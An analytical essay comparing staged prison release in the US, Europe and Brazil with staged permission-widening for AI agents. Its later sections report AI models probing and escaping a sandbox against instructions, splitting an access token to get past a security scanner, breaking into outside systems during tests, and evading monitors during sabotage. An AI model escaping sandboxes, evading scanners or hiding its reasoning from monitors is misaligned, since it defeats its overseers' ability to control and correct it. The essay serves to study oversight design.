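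The point at which researchers start counting failures probably matters as much. Researchers in France and Italy started when the sentence ended, so breaking the rules in semi-liberty or at Bollate did not itself count as a failure. In Iowa and Pennsylvania, they started when people left prison, just as halfway-house staff began watching them closely. If they had started when residents moved out, much of the difference might have disappeared. Pennsylvania's figures offer some support for this, since people who had got through the first six months did about equally well whether they had gone to a centre or straight home.

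The alternative to each programme may still explain why studies in France and Italy found larger reductions in new crime than those in Minnesota or Pennsylvania. If a prison makes people more likely to reoffend, almost any alternative will seem effective in comparison. Mastrobuoni and Terlizzese cite research from Texas in which prison increased reoffending and research from Norway in which it reduced it. The prisons that sent men to Bollate typically held almost 50% more people than they had places for. Replacing a year in a well-run Norwegian prison with a year at Bollate might reduce reoffending much less.

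A fair test would randomly assign eligible people to stay in prison, enter an intermediate stage or go straight to parole. Researchers would then count new crimes and returns to prison from the same date for all three groups. None of these studies did this, so differences between countries and in whom they selected could account for much of the pattern.

How much a person loses by failing also depends on where they would otherwise have been. Suppose 100 people enter a stage for six months, and staff send 25 of them back to prison after two. If all 100 would otherwise have been in prison, they have gained a combined 500 months of partial freedom. If all 100 would otherwise have been on parole, the 25 have lost a combined 100 months to prison, and the group has spent the other 500 under tighter control than on parole. A prison service could reasonably offer the stage to the first group even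 if it had no effect on crime, but the service would need good evidence that the stage prevents enough crime to justify the second group's loss of liberty.

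## Whether stages bring freedom forward or delay it

Many halfway houses hold both people who would otherwise be in prison and people who would otherwise be at home on parole. A placement can therefore bring freedom forward for the first group but delay it for the second.

If a state pays for 100 halfway-house stays of 120 days each, and 40 of the residents would otherwise have been in prison and 60 on parole, the stays replace 4,800 days in prison and 7,200 days on parole. A prison service that counts only the prison days avoided will report that its halfway houses bring freedom forward, and will miss the delay for the other 60 residents.

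Whether the residents gain freedom overall depends on how free the house is. Suppose a day in prison counts as 0, a day on parole as 1 and a day in the house as h, between 0 and 1. Over 120 days each, the forty residents who would otherwise be in prison gain 4,800 × h, and the sixty who would otherwise be on parole lose 7,200 × (1 − h). If h is 0.5, the gain is 2,400 and the loss is 3,600. The two are equal when h is 0.6. More generally, residents gain freedom overall only if the share of stays that replace prison is greater than 1 − h. That share must be more than 70 percent in a strict house where h is 0.3, but only more than 20 percent in a relaxed one where h is 0.8. A state can therefore improve the balance by choosing more residents who would otherwise be in prison or by loosening the rules.

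This leaves out residents who are sent back to prison. If Lee's estimate from Iowa applied to the sixty, eight or nine more of them would return within six months than if they had gone home.

A shortage of beds can also make a harmful requirement look helpful. Suppose a parole board agrees to release a man, but only to a halfway house, and the house is full for two months. Without the requirement, he would have gone home two months sooner. But because he leaves prison when a bed opens, the bed seems to be what got him out.

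### Earned credits and missing places

The modern federal system has no parole, so a prisoner who goes to a halfway house would usually have stayed in prison otherwise. The main exceptions are people who could have gone straight to home confinement and people whom a judge orders into a halfway house after their prison term.

Congress meant the First Step Act of 2018 to get people out sooner. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, or 15 days if their risk of reoffending stays minimum or low. If Martin, the invented prisoner serving ten years, earns the higher rate for 30 such periods, he has 450 days of credit. The Bureau of Prisons can use up to a year of it to start his supervised release early, and the other 85 days to move him sooner to a halfway house or home confinement.

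The act also requires the bureau's director to provide enough places for everyone who qualifies. GAO looked at 29,934 people who had enough credits to move between March 31 and December 31, 2024. The bureau had not applied all the credits earned by 21,190 of them, or 71 percent. Officials said a lack of places was one reason. Another was that some prisoners faced a detainer, a request by another authority to take them into custody when their federal term ended. The 71 percent includes anyone with unused credits, so it doesn't show how long people waited.

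The bureau doesn't know how many people in prison could already have moved. When GAO asked in August 2025, officials said they would have to read each prisoner's file to find out. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser who served a federal sentence for contempt of Congress, claims in *From Prison Cell to Federal Reform* (2026) that miscalculated credits kept tens of thousands of people in prison for months too long. He may be right that the problem was large, but he gives no source for that number.

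The shortage of halfway-house beds depends heavily on location. On September 30, 2024, 91 percent of the beds under contract were in use, leaving roughly 800 empty. But 57 of the 149 houses were at least 95 percent full, and an empty bed in another state is little help to someone who needs a job and a flat near his family. Of the 37 residents GAO interviewed, 28 were in a house outside the community where they wanted to live.

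The shortage is partly financial. Bureau officials told GAO that they usually start with the budget and then work out how many places it will buy. The bureau also paid halfway houses late about 70 percent of the time in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. One operator took out private loans to pay its staff, and another said that some houses would not renew their contracts because of late payment.

### Limits and directives in 2025

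In March 2025 the bureau told staff to allow people no more than 60 days in a halfway house or home confinement under the Second Chance Act, an older law that permits up to 365. A prisoner without credits who had expected the full year would have spent another 305 days in prison. The bureau blamed a temporary budget and exempted people in its residential drug programme and women returning to one area. In April it withdrew the limit because of concern about the effect on prisoners, who could again receive up to 365 days, but only if the bureau had places for them.

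On June 17, 2025, the bureau announced that a shortage of halfway-house beds should not delay anyone who qualified for home confinement and was suited to it, according to BOP Reform's *Does a Lompoc home-confinement referral need a halfway-house bed?* (2026). The bureau also said that time under the two laws should be added together.

This directive can help two people at once. If Martin can live with his sister, sending him straight to her flat gets him home sooner and leaves the last free halfway house bed for a man who would otherwise stay in prison because he has nowhere to live.

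Home confinement has limits too, because halfway-house staff supervise it. In September 2024 the bureau was using 121 percent of the home-confinement places in its contracts. A house can supervise more people at home more easily than it can add bedrooms, but its staff still have to visit them and test them for drugs.

In August 2025 the bureau began giving staff a projected date for home confinement that took both laws into account, and Sharman's *BOP Announces New Conditional Placement Date Calculation* reports a further change that October. Even with a directive and a projected date, staff must make a referral, get it approved and arrange the move. One resident told GAO that he had missed his date for home confinement because his case manager had not properly recorded that he had a suitable home.

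Delays also cost money, though the estimates are rough. BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026) puts the yearly cost of unused credits at about $93 million, within a range of $8 million to $313 million. It compares $130.31 a day for prison with $55.26 for home confinement, but the prison figure is for 2025 and the other is for 2020. The prison figure is also an average, so the bureau doesn't save that much when one person leaves. It spends less on food and medical care but still pays the same officers and heats the same building. Large savings come only if enough people leave for the bureau to close a unit.

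### When credits start to count

A prisoner could once earn credits only after he reached the prison where he would serve his sentence, even if he had spent months in other facilities first. Several courts found that the First Step Act contained no such condition. Some prisoners, including Brian DiPippa, brought these cases without a lawyer. DiPippa tells his story in the Civil Liberties Defense Center's *Pushing Back on the Bureau of Prisons*.

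The bureau changed its position in 2026 with an interim final rule, effective September 30, that lets eligible prisoners start earning credits when their prison term begins. The gain can be large for someone who waits a long time for a transfer. BOP Reform's *At Lompoc, which days count before someone arrives?* (2026) describes Dustin Chase, who reached the federal prison at Lompoc, California, 19 months after his sentencing. Credits for that whole period could total 190 to 285 days. A judge ordered the bureau to recalculate his credits but let it decide which of his activities qualified. People awaiting transfer may have few approved programmes to join.

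The bureau expects the rule to give affected prisoners nearly 24 extra days on average, according to IANS's *US expands prison time credits for foreign sentences*. The bureau estimates that each year 7,554 people could use extra credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement sooner, and 11,258 could leave halfway houses sooner for supervised release. If these estimates are right, the rule could free more halfway house places than it fills.

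Prisoners may still struggle to enforce their credits. William Maxwell says the bureau wrongly denied him credits that would have moved him to a halfway house or home confinement. He sought a writ of habeas corpus, which is used to challenge unlawful detention. According to Bloomberg Government's *Inmate Who Filed Own Appeal Gets Supreme Court Review*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, allows this only if winning would automatically shorten the sentence, not if it would only change the level of custody. The Supreme Court heard his case on November 2, 2026 (Newland 2026, *Justices Must Untangle Habeas Issues In First Step Act Case*).

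The Fifth Circuit's distinction is clear in law but doesn't match daily life well. A man who moves from a cell to his own flat gains much more freedom that day than when his sentence formally ends and a probation officer takes over. The Cato Institute (2026) stresses that supervision after prison also restricts liberty, and argues that credits should shorten it. Both points can be true, because each stage allows more freedom than the one before it but less than life without supervision.

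### A camp before the halfway house

On May 28, 2026, the bureau added a stage for some prisoners. Once someone has a date for a halfway house or home confinement, staff can move him to a minimum-security camp to wait for it. Staff are to begin with people in low-security prisons.

The Bureau of Prisons' *Strategic Expansion of Minimum-Security Camp Utilization* (2026) supports using camps more, partly because they resemble life outside more closely than other prisons do. The bureau expects them to strengthen family ties and prepare people better for release. Many camps have also had empty places, so filling them should cut costs.

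Because the person already has a date to leave, time in the camp should replace time in a stricter prison without adding to the total. That would be a clear gain even if the camp had no effect on crime. But the date may slip if new staff have to redo his paperwork or decide that he should finish a course first.

Suppose Martin is due at a halfway house in 120 days and spends the last 100 of them in a camp. On the earlier scale, score a day in his old prison as 0, in the camp as 0.1 and in the halfway house as 0.5. If he leaves for the halfway house on time, he gains 10 points from the camp. Each day of delay replaces a halfway-house day with a camp day and lowers his score by 0.4, so a delay of more than 25 days would leave him worse off than if he had never moved to the camp. The bureau could check for this by recording each person's planned and actual dates. It used to lack a system that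 could easily do so, but officials told GAO in September 2026 that a new one produces an updated credit worksheet for each prisoner every 30 days.

The bureau could also be tempted to keep people in camps to save money. It hopes to rely less on "higher-cost placements", which might mean stricter prisons or halfway houses. GAO found that prison costs more than a halfway house overall, but that prisons at some security levels have cost less than halfway houses in some years. If camps are cheaper, officials short of money could keep people there for several months instead of a few weeks.

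The policy excludes sex offenders, people facing deportation, members of certain gangs, terrorists, and anyone who needs close monitoring or has a recent record of serious misconduct. It also excludes anyone whose placement would pose "any identifiable risk to public safety". The last exclusion is odd, because the bureau has already decided to let these people live in a halfway house or at home. A man who seems too risky for a camp will go straight from a stricter prison to the community. If a gradual return helps, he may need it more than those who qualify. The exclusions will also create selection bias in the camps' favour.

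The bureau calls the policy "evidence-based" but cites no study. In *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?* (2007), the economists Keith Chen and Jesse Shapiro compared federal prisoners whose scores fell just above or just below the limit for minimum security. Those in stricter prisons were no less likely to reoffend, and perhaps more likely, although the sample was small. The Bollate study from Italy also favours less strict prisons. Each year that a prisoner was due to spend at Bollate reduced returns to prison by about 6 percentage points, so three months might reduce them by only 1.5 if the benefit builds up evenly. An American camp may also have little in common with Bollate. This evidence suggests that camps will do no harm, but it doesn't show that a few weeks in one will reduce crime.

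Whether transfers bring the promised closer family ties depends on where the camps are, since a move could take a prisoner nearer to his family or further away. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that about 41 percent of the federal prisoners it examined in September 2024 were more than 500 miles by road from home. Five weeks after the camp announcement, the Bureau of Prisons (2026) said it would close six prisons because of staff shortages and overdue repairs. The closures include camps at Big Spring and La Tuna in Texas and Lexington in Kentucky, and the camps at Morgantown and Duluth are to become low-security prisons. Filling the remaining camps may save the bureau money, but there will be fewer camps to which prisoners can transfer.

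Just Cause's *Defunding Camps Will Help Solve Crisis at Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2017), a campaign group's press release, argues that people whom the bureau trusts to stay in an unfenced camp could serve their sentences at home instead. This goes too far as a general rule, because someone who would never walk away from a camp might still commit fraud from home. The argument is harder to rebut when a person in a camp already has a date for home confinement and a home ready.

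### How one crime can close a stage

Bed shortages usually delay people one at a time, but a single terrible crime can close a stage to thousands of people in a few months.

In June 1986 William Horton failed to return to his Massachusetts prison from a weekend furlough. He was serving life without parole for murdering Joseph Fournier, a 17-year-old petrol station attendant, and had come back from nine earlier furloughs. In April 1987 he broke into a house in Maryland, where he tied up and stabbed Clifford Barnes and twice raped Barnes's fiancée.

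Victims and relatives, including Fournier's sister, campaigned against the programme, and a local newspaper investigated it. Governor Michael Dukakis at first defended the furloughs, which a Republican predecessor had introduced in 1972, but in April 1988 he signed a law ending them for people convicted of first-degree murder. George H. W. Bush's supporters used the case against Dukakis in that year's presidential election. Critics said a television advertisement showing a photograph of Horton, who is Black, exploited racial fear. After the election, politicians elsewhere had good reason to think they could lose their careers over a furlough.

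Ministers in England tightened temporary release after several serious crimes in 2013. That July, Ian McLoughlin, who had already killed two men, murdered Graham Buck while on day release from an open prison. Buck had gone to help a neighbour whom McLoughlin was robbing. The government brought in stricter risk assessments, required each release to have a clear purpose and barred most people who had previously absconded from open prisons. Temporary releases then fell sharply.

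In 2024 Brazil stopped letting prisoners in its semi-open prisons leave to visit their families. They had been allowed up to 35 days a year, in five visits of up to a week. That January, a man who had not returned from Christmas leave was accused of fatally shooting Roger Dias da Cunha, a police sergeant in Belo Horizonte. Congress then passed a bill that had been under discussion for years and named it after the sergeant. President Lula vetoed the ban on family visits, but Congress overrode him in May. Some prisoners can still leave to study.

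### The case for closing a stage and the cost

Victims have a strong case. When a person on leave commits a crime, he is outside because an official chose to let him out, whereas a person who has finished his sentence would have been free anyway. Buck's family had no say in that choice but suffered the consequences, and the fact that most releases go well is little comfort to them.

The purpose of the leave also matters. A man who will be free in six months needs to practise living outside, and the public benefits if he does it well. That argument was much weaker for Horton, who was never due for release, although Massachusetts governors sometimes shortened such sentences. It was reasonable to ask why the public should bear any risk to give him weekend leave.

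Officials have their own reasons to impose broad restrictions. After a murder, they may not know whether one governor made a bad decision or the whole selection method is faulty, so it makes sense to suspend similar releases until they find out. They also need public support to run the scheme, and ending leave for the most serious offenders may save it for everyone else. A fixed exclusion is also easier to apply than a forecast, and Horton's nine returns from leave without incident show how poor a forecast can be.

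The new law mostly harms prisoners who did what officials asked of them. At Christmas 2023, about 95 percent of Brazilian prisoners on temporary leave came back on time. The law treats a father who returned from every visit the same as a man who fled on his first. The father loses weekends with his children and has less reason to behave well in prison. A judge who later has to decide whether he is ready for more freedom will also have less evidence.

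Ending leave may also harm the public, though less visibly. Suppose 10,000 people a year take leave and commit five grave crimes while they are out. Suppose leave also lowers later reoffending by one percentage point, because people keep their family ties and find work. Ending it would then prevent the five grave crimes but lead 100 more people to reoffend. Most of those 100 offences would probably be less serious, so the choice is not obvious, but newspapers will report only the five as failures of the scheme. If leave has no effect on later crime, ending it makes the public safer, and the harm falls on prisoners and their families. The English and Canadian studies found a benefit from leave, but selection bias could account for it, so they can't settle whether leave reduces later crime.

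The effect of a new restriction depends heavily on how closely it fits the failure that prompted it. Massachusetts barred people convicted of the same crime as Horton from furlough. England barred previous absconders, which at least reflected their own conduct, but its other changes affected many people who had never broken a condition. Brazil ended family visits even for people with no history of fleeing or violence. A narrower response could suspend leave for people who resemble the offender, set a date for reviewing the suspension, and let those with a good record continue.

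Governments can also restore access to a stage, but often too late for the people who lost it. In 2019 ministers in England relaxed some of the rules so that more prisoners could go out to work. This did not help prisoners who had already been released, such as a man who reached an open prison in 2014 and went home in 2018.

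## How AI systems are given wider permissions in stages

AI companies also expand their systems' permissions in stages, because good behaviour under tight limits may not predict behaviour under looser ones. Most of these systems are agents, programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by searching the web, editing files or running commands on a computer.

Developers and users can widen an agent's permissions by letting more people use it, by giving it more tools and network access, or by letting it do more without a person's approval. Suppose a hospital has an agent that answers patients' letters. One clinic tries it before the others. At first the agent can read only the letters, and later it can also change appointments. A clerk approves every reply for a month, then only those that mention medication. These changes carry different risks. When more clinics use the agent,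 more people might misuse it or trust it too much. Once it can change appointments, a mistake could cancel an operation. When a clerk approves fewer replies, the staff might not notice a mistake in time.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats the tools an agent can use and the approval it needs as separate controls. An agent that can browse the web and run code has many tools, but it has little autonomy if it must ask its user before every step. An agent that runs all day unsupervised has a lot of autonomy, even if its only tool is a calculator.

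### Approval settings in Claude Code

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, lets users choose how often it asks for approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and its developer documentation describe these settings.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Plan | Read files and propose changes, but not edit the source files |
| Manual | Little beyond reading; it stops before most edits, commands and network connections |
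| Accept edits | Edit files |
| Auto | Whatever a second AI model, called the classifier, approves |
| Bypass permissions | Everything |

A user can switch between most of these modes by pressing two keys, and the agent does not need a good record first. Claude Code can also give parts of a job to helper agents, and Anthropic warns that these inherit the main agent's mode if that mode is accept edits, auto or bypass.

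By default, Claude Code used to ask permission before every file change and command. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode as a safer alternative to switching off these checks, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic made auto mode available to all users in July, and it has since become the default on several plans.

Users had already been loosening the permission settings themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule letting Claude Code run some commands without asking, and many of those rules allowed almost any command. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to take a single action.

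The 3 percent rejection rate may mean that people approve requests without reading them, or that nearly all the requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the user rejects 30. Those 30 could include all ten dangerous requests if the user read carefully, but would include fewer than one on average if the user chose at random. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show which explanation is right, because people may reject a plan only because they want the software to work differently.

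As with halfway houses, the effect of auto mode depends on the alternative. It tightens control over an agent if the user would otherwise have bypassed every check, and loosens it if the user would otherwise have read every request. The effect also depends on how many dangerous actions the classifier misses.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each step but also interrupted it more often. They may be supervising by watching for signs of trouble. That works if a person can see the problem and stop the agent in time, which is harder when an agent works for hours or can send something outside the company in a second.

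### A scale of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define the five levels of their scale by the user's role. They illustrate the scale with one agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. A user asks the agent to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Direct all the work |
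| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edit the plan or take over a task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the agent or request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it is stuck or needs a sign-off | Approve, refuse or supply a password |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

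Engineers have used such scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these five levels for assessing risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. The labels can be confusing because different scales use the same word for opposite roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the person and the agent leads.

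Morris and colleagues expect autonomy to rise as AI becomes more capable. Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a choice, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before each action. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would test it. A new tool or setting would invalidate the certificate, so an agent certified to edit documents would need another review before it could change a database.

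Their method for measuring autonomy fits this purpose less well. An evaluator first has the agent attempt a set of tasks alone and rates it at level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it fails, a person gives it more help in each round until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. The method measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to the limits its developer has set. It also doesn't show whether the agent is safe to leave alone, since an agent can finish a task by doing something its user would have forbidden.

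### A model that kept trying

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew a model from its own staff in 2026 and later restored access for some of them. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Some staff were using it under monitoring, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the incidents that followed.

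In the first, staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the barrier meant to keep it from reaching outside systems. It found one and submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point.

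OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the new method, and several later records relied on it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The leak seems to have done little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it by withdrawing its own model's access.

The second incident involved a problem that other AI systems had already solved in private submissions. The model tried to retrieve their answers from the system that scored them. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so that the scanner could not detect the whole token. It stated in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

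OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. It paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which the model had been bad at. A new monitor follows the whole task and can pause it until the user has reviewed what happened. Users can also see more of what the model has done.

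Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only ones that OpenAI judged low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

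This is reasonable evidence that the changes helped, but OpenAI doesn't say how many bad actions the monitor caught or missed, and if the monitor misses a new kind of misconduct, the record won't show it. The test also used situations that OpenAI already knew about, although OpenAI says the original tests failed because they did not anticipate what the model would do.

### Tests that reached real systems

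Developers often give agents the most freedom in tests because they assume nothing can get out. That assumption proved wrong several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later. OpenAI then added monitoring, isolated its test environments more thoroughly and deactivated one of the models involved.

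An article reposted by the office of US Representative Ted Lieu mentions security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Meta's model got into another organisation's system because an outside testing company had misconfigured a test and left the model with internet access.

Feng and colleagues suggest that developing a level 5 agent, which nobody can redirect, may be justifiable if it runs in a closed environment. These incidents weaken that suggestion. If the environment turns out to be open, the agent has internet access and can act without approval, a combination nobody decided to allow. A developer therefore has to test whether the environment is closed, as well as testing the agent, and watch for activity outside the environment.

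### The release of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it staged access mainly by user. In August it had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework for judging dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

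OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI wrote a new test using 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

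After the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no part, OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It delayed the largest training run for later versions until August 28, when new security requirements were in place.

OpenAI released Astra widely on September 3 but gave access to its most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers. Users of Daybreak Blue, an access tier for approved people who defend computer systems, were next. OpenAI set out this order in advance but did not say in its announcement how well the first tests had to go before it would widen access.

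For everyone else, the model refuses such requests, and other software also looks for misuse. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The other safeguards would have to stop the remaining 8.5 percent of requests to Astra.

Vetting users does little to prevent a model from doing harm that nobody asked for. To prevent such harm, OpenAI relies on training and on a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model very hard tasks and the opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

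OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of runs, and a result of zero is weaker evidence when there are few runs. If a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 runs, a model that attacks 3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing no attacks. Even so, the improvement over Sol on this test is far too large to be chance.

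OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But it also reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. If the flags depended partly on the written reasoning, weaker detection may explain some of the drop. The same problem distorts comparisons between closely and loosely supervised parolees.

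Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra attempted attacks during testing on people who maintain open-source software, which many other programs rely on. Independent testers also found that the model went beyond its assigned scope.

OpenAI's claim that Astra is its best-behaved model could still be true, since a model can overstep its limits in some tests but do so less often than earlier models. But these findings show that a perfect score on tests of one kind of temptation can be a poor guide to how a model handles another.

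### Wider access in November

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. It went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, a tier that requires separate approval. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that all approved Daybreak Red customers were to get access over the following weeks. By default, requests through the programming interface must come from approved networks, and OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the customer has authorised.

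With AI systems, a narrower group of users gets a more permissive model. On one test of attacks on remote systems, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, while Astra refused all of them even with Daybreak Blue access, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists a NATO agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to the company's cyber models.

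OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber went outside its permitted scope in 0.07 percent of test runs when it had no extra safety instructions, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor. The model has had little independent checking so far, and what independent tests found about Astra is a good reason to want more.

### Whether stages matter for the AI's own sake

Developers usually justify wider permissions by saying that people get more useful work from an agent that doesn't keep stopping to ask for approval. Some philosophers think the AI system might also have interests that its permissions affect.

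Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out in *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025) that safety measures can involve confining, watching, deceiving, altering and shutting down AI systems. Doing these things to a person would need a strong justification, and the same may be true for any AI systems that have, or come to have, interests that matter morally. They judge the tension between safety and welfare to be moderately strong, and recommend looking for measures that promote both and preparing to deal with the conflicts that remain.

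A developer may restrict an AI system because nobody knows how it will behave. If the system might have interests, the developer should try to find out how it behaves, and should loosen the restrictions in stages as good evidence shows they are no longer needed. Keeping them in place out of habit could wrong the system, if it can be wronged at all.

Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which describes the character and behaviour it wants from them and which it uses in training. Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude has moral status. For now it wants Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI, even where Claude thinks undermining it would be right, and it accepts that this may have drawbacks. It expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them improves, and aims to give Claude more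 autonomy. It treats giving AI systems great power that people could not take back as a much more serious step. The constitution sets no date for extending autonomy and no test that Claude must pass.

Many people think current AI systems have no interests. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive, which would make it unlikely in a language model running on ordinary computers. If he is right and only conscious beings have interests, then requiring Claude to ask for approval does it no harm, and a developer that dropped the requirement for Claude's sake would risk people's safety without benefiting anyone. Claude's own statements about what it wants are weak evidence either way, because it learned to write from human text and Anthropic trains it on how to think about its own nature.

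Even if Claude has interests, more autonomy may not serve them. A prisoner on weekend leave can see his children, whereas an agent switched from manual to bypass mode does the same programming job with fewer interruptions. Someone who takes the possibility of AI welfare seriously might therefore care less about approval settings than about how developers alter or shut down their models. The welfare argument is most persuasive against restrictions that add nothing to safety, because removing them would put nobody at risk even if the sceptics are right.

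## What staged AI permissions could borrow and should avoid

A developer who wants to drop the restrictions that add nothing to safety first has to identify them. Prison services have long faced a similar problem, but their studies measured people, so any application of their findings to the design of an AI system is an inference. People debating whether anyone should ever let a confined AI system out have already compared the decision to a parole board's, arguing that if a board can be right to free someone, an AI system's keeper could be too. That argument is about a single decision to release, whereas most of the prison evidence is about the stages before it.

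The prison record is most useful for showing mistakes in designing a stage, such as counting the wrong thing or sending the wrong people to it, because a software company could make the same mistakes. It is of little use where a stage's effect depends on having a human life, as when weekend leave lets a father see his children.

### How an AI agent differs from a prisoner

Martin's prison term ends on a fixed date, whatever officials think of him, so they have to prepare him for release by then. An AI agent has no such date, so its developer can keep it on read-only access forever. The developer never has to grant risky permissions to meet a deadline, but it also never has to ask whether the restriction still has a purpose.

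The agent also has no earlier freedom to regain. A judge who orders Martin into a halfway house after his prison term takes away freedom he would otherwise have had. A new agent starts with no access, so an unnecessary stage mainly hurts the people who wanted its work. It therefore seems reasonable, at least at first, to ask whoever wants to widen the agent's permissions to justify doing so.

Owen catches his train back to the open prison partly because he fears losing his next leave. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that the way we trust human operators does not transfer directly to AI, because a person who misuses authority usually suffers for it, while an AI system's mistakes harm the people and organisations around it. Moving an agent back to read-only access still limits the damage it can do, but a developer should not count on the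 threat of losing access to make it careful. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) tries to give agents something to lose, with a spending budget, a bonus for verified results and a reserve paid out only after enough reviews. If such rewards do change an agent's behaviour, they could also encourage it to keep its record clean until the review, as a large reward might encourage Owen to do.

The number of copies running matters more than any of this. Suppose a flaw makes an agent delete the wrong file once in every 10,000 tasks. A trial of 200 tasks has a 98 percent chance of missing it. If the developer then runs enough copies to do 50,000 tasks a day, the copies will delete the wrong file about five times a day. Running more copies is therefore a step up in permission, even if each copy can do no more than before.

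But copies also make it much easier to run a good experiment than it is in a prison. A developer can randomly assign half of an agent's tasks to go through a stage and let the other half skip it, with the same version of the agent doing both.

An AI agent can become something its user never assessed while its permissions stay in force, whereas a man who moves to an open prison is still the man the panel assessed. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) give the example of a coding agent that a user allows to find out why a test failed. Later it saves text from an untrusted source as a rule for future work, or hands the next job to a helper agent that releases software. The user assessed neither arrangement. Zhang and Zhang propose that the user state in advance which changes leave a permission valid, and suspend it after any other change. They would treat a new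 phase of work the same way, because an agent that moves from testing software to releasing it can do more harm even if the agent itself hasn't changed. Their paper presents a formal model, and they have not measured how often agents keep their permissions after changing in these ways.

An agent's abilities can also grow during a stage, which may make the same permissions more dangerous. Read-only access to a company's code is a small risk if the agent can barely follow the code, but a larger one if it can find security flaws. Prison staff hope that Owen will learn during a stage, but if an agent learns, its entry test may no longer reflect what it can do.

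### Real work and recognisable tests

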